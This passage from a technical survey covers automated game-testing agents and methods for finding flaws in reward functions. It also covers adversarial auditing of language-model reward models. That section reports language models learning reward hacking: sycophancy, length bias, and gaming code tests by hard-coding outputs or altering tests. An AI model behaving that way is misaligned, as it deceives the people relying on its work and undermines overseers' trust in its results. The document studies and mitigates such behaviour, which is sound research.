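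Both of these testers read positions and other internal data from the game, so someone has to connect them to the game's code. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022) built *Inspector*, a tester that sees only screenshots, as a player does. It explores using a random-network-distillation bonus computed from the screen. When it recognises an important object, it stops exploring and imitates human testers. The human testers had walked in a circle around health packs to check that they looked right from every side. The recogniser, trained on 20 labelled images, found the health pack in seven of nine new ones.

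Liu and colleagues ran the tester on two sample games for the Unreal Engine, a shooter and an action role-playing game. It covered more of both maps than a human tester or a random agent did. On the much smaller role-playing map, the random agent also did well and missed only some regions at the edge.

The tester also found two faults that nobody had planted, which Liu and colleagues call potential bugs. In a corner of the shooter map, the character could jump and end up standing in mid-air. In the other game, it could step into a rock. The tester found both during exploration, so imitating human testers contributed to neither. Liu and colleagues had to recognise the faults themselves, because the tester has no component for that. They suspected that a human tester would not easily have found these spots, but their comparison with the human tester measured only coverage.

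Production use looks more modest. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space and kept scripted bots for other behaviour. This fits the advice of Bergdahl and colleagues, who found in their own production work that learning agents do better on single, well-isolated tasks, as a complement to scripts.

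### Searching without learning

Lu and colleagues argue that testers can do without machine learning altogether. They compared their version of Go-Explore, which takes random actions and restarts every 128 steps, with an agent trained by random network distillation and with plain random play. They tested on three maps: a small one, 100 metres on a side, with two planted bugs; a cityscape 1.5 kilometres on a side; and a multi-level map with difficult geometry. Sixteen agents explored each map at once, and the researchers repeated each test four times.

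The researchers used the game's *navigation mesh* to pick out suspicious positions. This mesh is a set of connected polygons marking the ground that computer-controlled characters can walk on. If an agent gets more than 3 metres from the mesh, the software marks its position as unexpected. If no agent reaches some part of the mesh, something may be blocking the way.

On the small map, Go-Explore consistently found both planted bugs. One was a badly configured section that let agents climb onto the boundary wall and fall off the map. The other was a block that agents could enter although it should have been solid. On the larger maps, agents got on top of tall structures and dropped into places outside the intended area. The researchers had not planted these faults, and they do not say how many there were. They compared Go-Explore with the curious agent only on coverage. On both large maps,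 Go-Explore was the only method that reliably covered the navigation mesh, which took 10 hours on one machine, while the curious agent made little progress.

They argue against learning because Go-Explore is simpler, needing no neural network, reward or graphics card, and because an archive, unlike a network that estimates novelty, keeps a record of earlier places. The visit counts that Gordillo and colleagues used also keep such a record, so the second argument is stronger against random network distillation than against curiosity in general.

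The two teams' results for random agents are harder to reconcile, because random agents with restarts stalled on one map and outperformed a learning agent on the others. One likely reason is how often the agents restarted. Gordillo and colleagues let each episode run for 3,000 steps, so a random agent spent most of its time wandering far from its starting point. With a restart every 128 steps, a random agent makes many short attempts from promising places, and a lucky attempt provides a new starting point. The maps may also differ in how many exact moves in a row they require. Neither team ran the other's method on its own map, so we don't know whether frequent restarts would have got random agents across the rocks and up the walls on the Electronic Arts map.

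The speeds are also hard to compare, because the two groups of agents had to reach different kinds of points. The cityscape agents had to come within a metre of points sampled from a mesh of walkable ground, while the curious agents' 25,000 points included places that players could reach only by jumping and climbing. The cityscape has nine times the ground area of the other map, and a twentieth as many agents covered it in less than half the time.

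Lu and colleagues also tried restarting the search from points close to unvisited parts of the navigation mesh. On the cityscape, this covered the mesh fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than restarting from rarely visited places. Bugs of this kind show up as positions off the mesh, so a team that judged its testers by mesh coverage might choose the one that finds fewer bugs.

### Covering doors, buttons and code

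An agent's position describes a game poorly when the important changes happen to objects. In Lab Recruits, a maze game for research, buttons open and close doors, sometimes several at once and sometimes out of sight. Ferdous and colleagues described each situation by the doors and buttons the agent could see and whether each was open or pressed. The more the agent's current view differed from the most similar one in its memory, the more reward it earned. In this game, coverage is the share of possible conditions, such as "door 3 open", that the agent has observed.

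They compared the curious agent with one that received a reward only for reaching its goal:

| Level | Curious agent | Goal-rewarded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, 3 doors | 100% | 100% |
| 4 rooms, 8 doors | 100% | 60% |
| 8 rooms, 16 doors | 92% | 80% |
| Large maze, 14 doors | 80% | 40% |
| Large maze, 19 doors | 55% | 40% |

While reading the training logs, the researchers also noticed two mistakes in the level design that they had not planted: a misplaced button and a faulty link between a button and a door. Both were in the 19-door maze, where the curious agent had its lowest coverage. A random generator had built that level, and it may simply have contained more mistakes. Coverage measures how thoroughly agents have searched a level, but the number of bugs they find also depends on how many the level contains.

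The maze also makes it hard for an agent to learn what its actions do. It may press a button and never see the door open, because the door is in another room. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) added a second agent that takes no actions and only reports what it sees to the first. They prepared 15 levels, ran the pair and a single agent ten times on each, and obtained results for 12. The pair covered significantly more door and button conditions on nine of these levels and was significantly faster on eight. On the medium-sized levels, the pair covered more than 70 percent of the conditions and the single agent less than 60 percent. On the largest levels, coverage peaked at around 55 percent. Ferdous and colleagues did not count bugs and left the detection of erratic behaviour to later work.

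Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) question in *CA2* whether a tester should measure states at all. Two visits to the same state can run different parts of the program, depending on what the agent does there. For example, opening a chest and hitting it with a sword may start from the same position but call different functions (named blocks of code that each do a particular job). An agent could therefore visit every place in a game without running a faulty function.

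Their agent therefore observes the *call stack*, here a record of the functions its last action triggered, alongside the usual view of the game. It receives no bonus for novelty, so it is not a curious agent. It trains on recordings of human testers, about 100,000 steps for the survival game Crafter and 20,000 for a simpler robot game. At test time it receives the name of a function and tries to trigger that function by playing the game.

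In Crafter, the best version of the agent reached its target function in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 49 percent for the same agent without the call stack. In the robot game, the figures were 47 and 41 percent. The share of functions the agent ran at least once across all its tests rose from 93 to 97 percent in Crafter and from 72 to 79 percent in the robot game. Adaikkappan and colleagues did not count bugs either.

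Running a function is also limited evidence of thorough testing. Luo and colleagues point out that a test can run a function without entering a rare branch or using the combination of values that causes a fault. They recommend comparing such testers by the faults and behaviours they expose for the same testing effort, instead of by coverage alone.

### More coverage, fewer bugs

One earlier experiment had reported both numbers side by side. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, worked on a map about as large as the one Gordillo and colleagues used, with moving platforms and elevators, and planted bugs in it. They chose four goal areas that were especially hard to reach. For each of them, a person demonstrated the intended route six times. The method, called curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories, trains agents to explore in the neighbourhood of these demonstrations:

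reward = α · r_novelty + (1 − α) · r_imitation + r_goal

Here r_novelty is a random-network-distillation bonus, r_imitation rises as the agent behaves more like the demonstrator, and r_goal is 10 for every step spent in the goal area. The program draws α at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode and shows it to the agent. A single policy learns the whole range of behavior, from copying the demonstrated route at α = 0 to looking for a completely different way to the goal at α = 1.

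The program also uses the novelty bonus to pick out unusual paths to the goal. By the end of training, the bonus is low along the demonstrated routes because agents have followed them so often. For each episode that had an α of at least 0.5 and reached the goal, the program averages the bonus along the path. If the average is above a threshold, the program highlights the path for the designers as a suspicious way of getting to a place they know.

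The researchers compared the method with pure curiosity, pure imitation and a fixed, equal mixture of the two:

| Method | States visited | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-conditioned trajectories | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed mixture | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |

Agents driven by curiosity alone visited 25 percent more states than those using the new method but found three fewer bugs. Among the other three methods in the table, the ones that visited more states also found more bugs, so coverage mattered, but so did where the agents spent their time. A demonstration leads agents to places where a shortcut would be valuable, and the reward for reaching the goal encourages them to practise using it. One planted glitch let a character jump repeatedly without landing, and the agent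 learned to use it deliberately to get over a wall, which takes more than triggering it once.

The test's design favoured the new method. The results come from the four areas for which the researchers had supplied demonstrations, so visiting extra states elsewhere may have done little to raise the curious agents' bug count. The table also gives one figure per method with no measure of spread, and a difference of three bugs could be due to chance.

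The gap in the last column is much larger. The curious agents ran into ten bugs, but the analysis highlighted only three. Sestini and colleagues note that without demonstrations, there is no way to tell whether a path is suspicious or a normal way to play. A designer would have had to search the training records by hand to find the other seven bugs.

The researchers also tried the method on a level based on the shooter Doom, with the enemies removed. The program highlighted one route over a raised spot that players were not supposed to reach, and another that skipped part of the level through a narrow gap between two walls. It also highlighted a hidden path, which may be intentional in a game like Doom. The researchers describe examples from this test but give no counts.

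Because the agents rely on demonstrations, each area needs its own training run, and agents can miss bugs far from the demonstrated routes. Sestini and colleagues were experimenting with a second round of training that uses the suspicious routes from the first as new demonstrations, so that the agents search further out each time.

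## How can a search be aimed at flaws in the reward?

Most of the faults that curious agents found in game worlds were places where a character got stuck or should not have been able to go. A flaw in a reward function may not involve an unusual place. The following racing task, invented for illustration, has such a flaw.

Driving from start to finish takes 50 steps. Crossing the finish line gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. To guide beginners, the designer has put a checkpoint after every 5 steps of the course, with the last one at the finish line, and each adds 3. An agent that races therefore collects 100 + 10 × 3 = 130. But a checkpoint becomes active again soon after the agent crosses it, and the track is wide enough to turn round in. An agent can therefore cross the same checkpoint every 5 steps until the episode reaches its time limit of 300 steps, collecting 60 × 3 = 180.

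An agent that circles 50 times and then races to the finish gets an even higher reward, 150 + 130 = 280. A tester who only checked whether agents finished would see nothing wrong with it.

An agent that seeks novelty may drive round this loop once without detecting the flaw. The first lap takes it through a few new positions, but a second would add none, so it moves on. Its records will show only positions where a car would normally be. In contrast, once an agent that seeks score has tried the loop a few times, training reinforces circling, and the agent stops trying other things. If the track had a second flaw worth 150, this agent would have no reason to use it until somebody repaired the first.

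### Adding up the reward around a loop

The checkpoint bonuses are an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding reward to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which kind of shaping is safe. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as the distance the car has covered. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

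F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward's value for every step the agent has to wait for it. Adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the rules of the environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that did not have F's form.

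*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on that paper, gives an example of the flaw described earlier, in which an agent earns reward by pacing back and forth. A cyclist gets a reward of −1 for every move, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, so moving forward and then back earns 1 in total. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

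This mistake has happened in practice. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The theorem suggests a check that a tester can run on recorded play. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the shaping reward along a path from s₀ to sₙ is

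[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the path returns to its starting state, the two remaining terms cancel as well. The shaping rewards around any cycle must therefore add up to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). The bonuses in the racing task break this rule because they add up to 3 over a lap round the checkpoint.

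This check would make a novelty seeker much more useful, because one recorded lap is enough to show that a loop's rewards add up to a positive total. The agent doesn't need to repeat the loop or pursue the score. A tester could store the reward for every step between two states and use a standard graph algorithm to find cycles with a positive total. The connectivity graph that Gordillo and colleagues built for their game map already records the links between places, but not the rewards.

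A positive sum shows a repeatable source of reward only if the path returns to the same state, which includes more than position. If checkpoints disappeared permanently once a car crossed them, a second lap would earn no reward, but a tester who recorded only positions would still think after the first lap that the loop could be repeated for more. Replaying the loop several times would show whether the reward continues.

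The task's own rewards and penalties also count. If the bonus in Klassen's example had been 1 instead of 3, the shaping reward for a round trip would still have been positive, but the two moves would have carried a total penalty of 2, so an agent would have gained nothing by riding back and forth. A loop is an exploit only if its total reward is positive and the designer did not intend the repetition. A patrol robot, for instance, should earn a positive reward on every round.

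A route can give too much reward without containing a loop. Suppose a downhill course splits into two branches that later join, with no way back up, and the bonuses on one branch add up to 30 and on the other to 3. Agents will prefer the first branch even if it is somewhat slower. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) provides a check that testers can use to catch such cases. It compares pairs of two-step routes that share a start state and an end state. With potential-based shaping, both routes always give the same total bonus. If any two moves from a state can also lead to a common state one step later, then finding no difference between the routes in any pair proves that the shaping is safe.

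### What discounting changes

With discounting, the loop rule no longer holds in its simple form. Jenner and colleagues give the discounted shaping reward along a path of T steps as

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

For a closed path this equals −(1 − γᵀ) · Φ(s₀), which is usually not zero. A designer might choose minus the distance to the goal as the potential. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still 10 metres from the goal then receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Standing still gives the agent no advantage, even though it looks like an exploit. Over an endless episode the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, and the agent would get the same total from shaping on any other endless path from that spot.

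Safe shaping can reward a move in the wrong direction. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that with negative potentials, small steps backwards earn a positive shaping reward. In the example just given, this applies to steps of up to about 10 centimetres. With positive potentials, small steps forward earn a negative shaping reward. A tester who flagged every positive loop would therefore raise false alarms. With discounting, the tester has to compare routes that have the same start, end and length.

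Discounting can also make a real flaw harmless for a particular learner. In the racing task, the totals change as follows:

| Discount factor | Racing at once | Circling until time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 180 |
| 0.999 | 124.4 | 155.3 |
| 0.99 | 84.3 | 55.9 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, even a single lap before racing on lowers the agent's return. The lap earns a bonus worth 2.9 but delays all later rewards by five steps, which reduces their value by 4.2. The reward function is just as flawed as before, and the exploit would reappear if the team later raised the discount factor to 0.999. The team should therefore screen with the learner's own discount factor and screen again whenever it changes.

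Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero in the final state, even if the episode ends only because time runs out. Otherwise the agent keeps whatever potential it has at that moment, and it can gain by ending in a high-potential state. A safe version of the racing bonus would set the potential to 3 times the number of different checkpoints crossed so far, and to zero at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the agent would still collect bonuses along the way but lose them all on the last step, so it would earn a total of 100 for finishing and nothing for circling.

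### Barring each exploit once an agent has found it

The loop check works when a tester can record states precisely enough to see them recur, but states hardly ever recur in a fast sports game. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, RAID, in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*. They tried it at Electronic Arts on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The game's software controls the goalkeeper, and human testers look for ways of scoring that work too often. The testers have to start again whenever developers change the goalkeeper or the game.

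In the search, the agent plays a single attacker against the goalkeeper. It receives a reward for every goal and smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and taking shots that the game rates as promising. It uses the same buttons and sticks as a human player. To rule out superhuman reactions, the researchers let it act only every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements. The learning algorithm also rewards varied actions, so the agent explores for a while before settling on a strategy.

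Fuchs and colleagues first ran this set-up 20 times with different random starting conditions. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine ended with a snap shot from the left side of the goal and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. The ordinary search for score had thus found two strategies, and the developers would have had to repair the goalkeeper before it could find a third.

RAID instead changes the reward after each run:

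1. Train an agent until it scores on 90 percent of attempts or has not improved for 50,000 steps.
2. Let the best version of it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position of the shots and the most common type of shot.
3. Add this pair to a list of known strategies.
4. Train a new agent from scratch. It receives no reward for a strategy that resembles one on the list.

Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 metres of each other, so a backhand and a snapshot from the same spot count as different. The researchers chose this rule with the game's developers so that testers without training in machine learning could understand and adjust it. They don't list strategies that score less than 10 percent of the time, since a later agent might make the same idea work better. MAP-Elites also keeps strategies that differ from one another,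 but it improves many of them at the same time, while RAID finishes one before starting the next.

The 30 rounds took 48 hours on a single computer with one graphics card. The first ten rounds each produced a strategy above the 10 percent threshold. After that, failures became common, and only three of the last eleven rounds succeeded. In all, 19 of the 30 rounds added a strategy to the list. A second experiment of ten rounds took 14 hours. Most of its strategies resembled those of the first, but each experiment produced some that the other did not.

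When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, which were still there because the experiment used an outdated version of the game. The researchers do not report how many exploits the testers knew of in total, so the share that RAID missed is unknown. They also do not report whether any of the other strategies was an exploit that the testers had overlooked.

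The agents also exposed flaws in the researchers' rule for what counts as new. Some learned to score without taking a shot. The software recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it did not list these goals properly. The researchers then extended the definition to use the puck's last position before the goal when there is no shot. The rule is itself a specification, and a search can find gaps in it as it does in the reward.

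Averaging the shot positions caused another problem. In one round, the agent learned to shoot from two different positions, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn reward for them. In the worst case, an agent might take half its shots from each of two spots 5 metres apart. The average would be 2.5 metres from each spot, so RAID would bar neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before averaging them.

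Testers can also start the search with their own list of strategies to ignore, either ways of scoring that the designers want or exploits that they cannot fix yet. This saves time but could hide a flaw, because RAID describes a strategy by how the episode ends. In the racing task, an agent that circles 50 times and then crosses the line ends its episode just as an agent that races as intended does. If testers had listed finishing as an intended strategy, the search would reward neither agent.

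### Repairing the reward between rounds

RAID withholds reward only from its searching agents and leaves the goalkeeper as it was. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a similar cycle to repair the reward itself. They start from a *proxy reward*, the reward as written when it differs from what the designer wants, and train a policy on it. People then compare episodes from this policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as an older controller or a few simple rules. From these judgments, a neural network learns a correction g for each step:

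repaired reward = proxy reward + g

Many corrections would fit the same judgments, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. When the proxy already ranks two episodes as the person did, the method tries to leave their rewards alone. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's. The reasoning is that most known reward hacks come from rewards that are too high. In the racing task, a person would prefer an episode that finishes to one that circles, though the proxy gives the first 130 and the second 180. The correction would lower the reward for driving in circles. The researchers then train a new policy on the repaired reward and repeat the cycle.

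On reward-hacking benchmarks, this method took far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward function from people's preferences. But the preferences in these experiments were simulated. A human judge might well approve of an agent that circles 50 times and then finishes, especially if they saw only the end of the episode. As with RAID, each round can correct only what the latest policy does.

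### Searching for an environment where the reward fails

A reward can work well in every situation the designer has checked and still fail in another. If the racetrack were too narrow for the agent to turn round, the checkpoint bonuses would do no harm, and no search on that track would reveal the flaw. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore searches for new environments instead of new behaviour.

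Their example is a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars, and the designer chooses the weights. The method treats these weights as evidence of what the designer wants, valid only for the road layouts that the designer had in view. If w̃ stands for the chosen weights and w\* for the true ones, it assumes that

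P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · R_w\*(ξ))

Here ξ is the car's best path under the chosen weights in environment M, and R_w\*(ξ) is the reward the path would earn under the true weights. The constant β represents the designer's competence. In words, designers tend to choose weights that lead to good driving on the roads they are looking at. Many sets of weights do that equally well on an easy road, so the method keeps a range of candidates for the true weights.

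It then searches possible layouts for the one that would narrow this range the most, which is one where the candidates would make the car drive differently. The designer watches the car there under the current reward and revises the weights if necessary, and then the method proposes another layout. He and Dragan did not program the method to look for failures, but it tended to propose layouts where the current reward failed.

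With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than picking layouts at random or picking the most crowded ones. Some of the useful layouts looked easy. In one, two other vehicles on a fairly empty road were enough to make the car crash. The researchers also tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. Rewards designed with the method's layouts led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

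He and Dragan argue that a simpler search, which looks directly for layouts where the car breaks one of those seven rules, would miss too many failures. Several layouts that the experts rated as clear failures broke none of the rules, for example because the car only just avoided a collision. Their own approach relies on the designer to recognise bad driving in the layouts it proposes. It also assumes that some set of weights gives the right behaviour everywhere, although designers can add features along the way.

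The method takes a lot of computation because it has to work out the best path under every candidate set of weights for every layout it considers. That was feasible in a simple driving simulation with a fast planner. It would take too much computation if each path required a full run of reinforcement learning, and He and Dragan leave that problem open.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a newer paper, also searches for revealing environments but addresses a different fault, in which agents learn to pursue the wrong goal because it coincides with the right one throughout training. An adversary keeps changing the training environments to maximise *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. This produces situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour. But regret is calculated from the reward function, so if the reward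 is wrong, the adversary's measure of regret is wrong too.

### When the reward is a neural network

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned from human comparisons to score answers. (Some rewards come instead from programs that check the answer, and a later section covers attacks on those.) A tester cannot read a reward model's rules or separate its score into a task reward and a bonus, but can train a policy against it and see what the policy learns.

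In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use two opposing models to search for flaws in the reward. They train the first, a language model called the *hack agent*, to score highly with a frozen copy of the reward model. The second, the *auditor*, is a small network that learns to distinguish honest answers from exploits. It takes as input the reward model's internal activity just before the final score, because the score itself cannot separate the two. In a test on 500 honest answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the honest answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor's average estimate that an answer was honest was 0.89 for the honest answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

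The auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but some of the hack agent's answers score highly because they are good. Beigi and colleagues therefore rate each answer as a likely exploit with the formula

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the hack agent's answer outscores the one that people preferred for the same question, and is zero if it scores no higher. C uses the reward model's internal activity to measure how much the agent's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.8, the rejected one 0.4 and the agent's 1.0. Then G is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and if C is 0.2, S is 0.4. A high S means that the agent's answer outscored the preferred one for some reason other than the qualities people liked.

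The hack agent loses reward when the auditor recognises its answers as exploits. This has much the same effect as RAID's list: once the auditor has learned to detect a trick, that trick stops earning reward and the hack agent must find another. Here, though, a network determines which tricks are alike, rather than a distance rule chosen by people. A further penalty keeps the answers close to normal language, which prevents gibberish but also keeps the search away from exploits that look like gibberish.

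Afterwards, the researchers train the actual learner and multiply each reward by a power of the auditor's estimate. When that power is 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps about 79 percent of its reward and one with 0.21 keeps about 4 percent. They tested this on three known kinds of reward hacking. *Sycophancy* here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias means writing long answers because the reward model favours them. Code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. The results for the model Llama-3.1-8B were:

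| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The third column of figures is the most relevant to screening before training. The researchers retrained the reward model on the hack agent's answers, then trained the learner in the usual way. This removed a good part of the reward hacking, so finding exploits in advance did help harden the reward model. But code gaming was still more than eight times as common as before reinforcement learning. Even with the auditor checking every answer, the learner gamed the tests in nearly a fifth of cases.

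An auditor also doesn't always recognise new kinds of exploit. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length bias, or the reverse, it still did fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When they trained it on code gaming and tested it on either of the other two, or the reverse, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and it may miss exploits that resemble the answers people preferred, as well as faults in the human comparisons themselves.

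### An exploit that the search never saw

All these searches depend on what the environment contains while they run. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this by searching for a good curiosity-like bonus. The bonus treats the agent as having four needs, which the agent satisfies by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers determine how much each need matters, how far an event reduces it, and how fast it grows back. The bonus at each step is the fall in total need.

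Two search methods each tried 120 settings of the twelve numbers on two small puzzles with keys and doors. Metoyer selected a setting from the more sophisticated search. On one of the puzzles, agents with the resulting bonus solved 84 percent of episodes, averaged over all of training, while agents that received only the task's reward solved 29 percent. On a third puzzle, which the search had not used, the figures were 46 percent and 0.4 percent.

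Metoyer then added a button that let agents set all four needs to zero without a penalty. Before running the test, he calculated that pressing it at the start would earn 0.64, the most the bonus could yield in an entire episode, and predicted that learning would collapse. In new runs on the first puzzle, average success fell from 83 percent without the button to 14 percent with it, about half the rate of agents with no bonus. Only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the puzzle with the button, compared with all 20 without it.

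The loop check would not have caught this. The bonus is the difference between the total need before and after a step, so without discounting it adds up to zero whenever the agent and its needs return to an earlier state. Pressing the button again recovers only the bonus lost as the needs grew since the last press. The agents also did not collect much more bonus with the button, averaging 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592 without it. But they could now get nearly all of it without touching a key or a door, so the bonus no longer guided them towards the solution. In an earlier study with a hand-made bonus, Metoyer had seen agents press such a button and stop solving the task even though solving it was still the best policy. Checks on which policy gets the most reward can therefore miss a shortcut that stops a learner from finding that policy.

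The experiment covers one bonus, one puzzle and one shortcut. Metoyer recommends selecting rewards in environments that include foreseeable exploits, such as a reset button, and using tasks that differ more in structure than his two did.

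## How does a tester tell a bug from a strange but legitimate event?

A searching agent produces a long record of events, and a person or another program has to work out which are faults. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*. The agent's reward doesn't help, because a curious agent gets the same bonus for finding a hidden cave as for finding a hole in the floor, and a score-seeking agent gets points whether it plays well or cheats. A test oracle therefore needs a separate source of information about what should have happened.

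### Separating the judge from the player

Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, used separate programs to play games and to check for bugs. They made three small grid games in which the player fetches a key and leaves through a door, and planted 45 bugs by editing the games' rule files. Agents played the games, and the software then replayed each sequence of actions, repeatedly comparing the game with a design the developer had written. The design was a graph of permitted story steps and a list of constraints. For example, the player's position must never overlap a wall, and a player who dies must have touched fire.

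Some agents followed the paths in the developer's graph and also tried things that should not work, such as attacking the key or walking into a wall. The researchers kept a separate record of what each agent had tried, because walking into a wall that works correctly leaves the game unchanged. Other agents learned their goals from 427 recordings of 15 human testers and pursued them on different levels.

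Together, the humans found all the bugs in one game and 90 percent in each of the other two. The best agents found every bug in the smallest game, but they trailed the humans by about 10 percentage points in the second and by more in the third. In all three games, agents that also tried forbidden actions found more bugs than agents that only followed the designed paths.

These bugs were easy for the oracle to identify because they were departures from an existing written design. The oracle did not check for visual glitches. It would also have missed a mistake in the design itself, because the game would have matched the design.

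### Rules that apply to a single run

Few developers have such a complete design, but some rules hold in almost any game. The program should not crash, and certain conditions, called *invariants*, should always hold, such as a player's health staying at or above zero. Two of Wuji's oracles check for crashes and invalid states. *World of Bugs* (2022), a platform for testing bug detectors, notes that rules rarely catch faults in a game's story, the player's progress or the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. Rules can also miss visual faults. Luo and colleagues cite a study of bug reports at the games company NetEase, which found that graphical glitches were frequent and that tests for crashes alone missed them.

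A geometric rule has to specify where players are allowed to be. Gordillo and colleagues had designers draw boundaries by hand, while Lu and colleagues flagged any position more than 3 metres from the navigation mesh. But the mesh may not cover the whole map, and it often has gaps that a character cannot cross by walking. The rule can therefore flag a player who jumps onto a distant rock, even if the designer intended that jump. It also misses a character stuck inside a wall one metre from the mesh.

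The software that reports events can also be faulty. Developers usually test self-driving software in a simulator, whose collision detector registers crashes. If the detector misses a collision, a test that counts collisions will record the drive as safe. *ICSFuzz* (2024) searched for bugs in these detectors and criticised earlier work for overlooking the simulators' reliability.

### Relations between two runs

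A tester who does not know the right result may still know how two results should be related. Checking that relation is called *metamorphic testing*. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Since sin(π − x) = sin x, the program has a bug if it returns different values for x and π − x. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, shifts and rotates a robot's entire mission and checks that its path shifts and rotates too. This check would miss a robot that always drove at half the intended speed, because its path would still shift and rotate with the mission.

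*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used relations of this kind to test four physics engines, the software that calculates how simulated bodies move. The engines were Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Each simulated bouncing balls and one other scene, such as a robot arm.

Their check on motion compares two runs with the same outside forces. If the system is free of randomness, chaos and friction, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state. The program therefore reports an error when

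‖s_T − s_T′‖ < ε_F although ‖s₀ − s₀′‖ > ε_I

Here s₀ and s₀′ are the starting states, s_T and s_T′ are the final states, and the two ε are thresholds for "nearly the same" and "clearly different". Friction would violate the rule, because a puck pushed from the left and one pushed from the right can stop in the same place.

These engines also calculate *gradients*, which a learning algorithm uses to estimate how a small change in the starting state would change the final state. To check them, the program nudges the starting state and then follows the gradients to bring the final state back to where it was. Correct gradients shrink the gap between the two final states almost to zero, so the program reports an error if the gap stays above a threshold.

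A tester can also cause false alarms by starting from an impossible state. When Xiao and colleagues generated robot-arm poses at random, more than 70 percent were clearly invalid, for example with the hand inside a hard surface. Brax simulated such poses without giving any warning. The researchers instead started from a state they knew to be valid, ran the simulation forward and used the resulting states as starting points. The program first tested the states farthest from any that had already passed its tests, much as novelty search prefers unfamiliar behaviour. This ordering typically raised the number of errors found by 30 to 40 percent.

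Out of 80,000 test inputs, 5,932 produced errors. Crashes were rare, with 23 in one Taichi scene and a recurring crash in a version of Nimble, so checking only for crashes would have missed nearly all the errors. The researchers treat 341 of the errors as possible false alarms because they showed no recognisable pattern. Many inputs can also trigger the same bug. By publication, the researchers and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two.

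One of the seven faults was in the Nimble engine, which applied each impulse twice when several bodies collided at once, doubling the total momentum. Brax registered contact between bodies only at the end of each time step, even if they had touched earlier. A user had independently complained that this delay led to poor results when training an agent.

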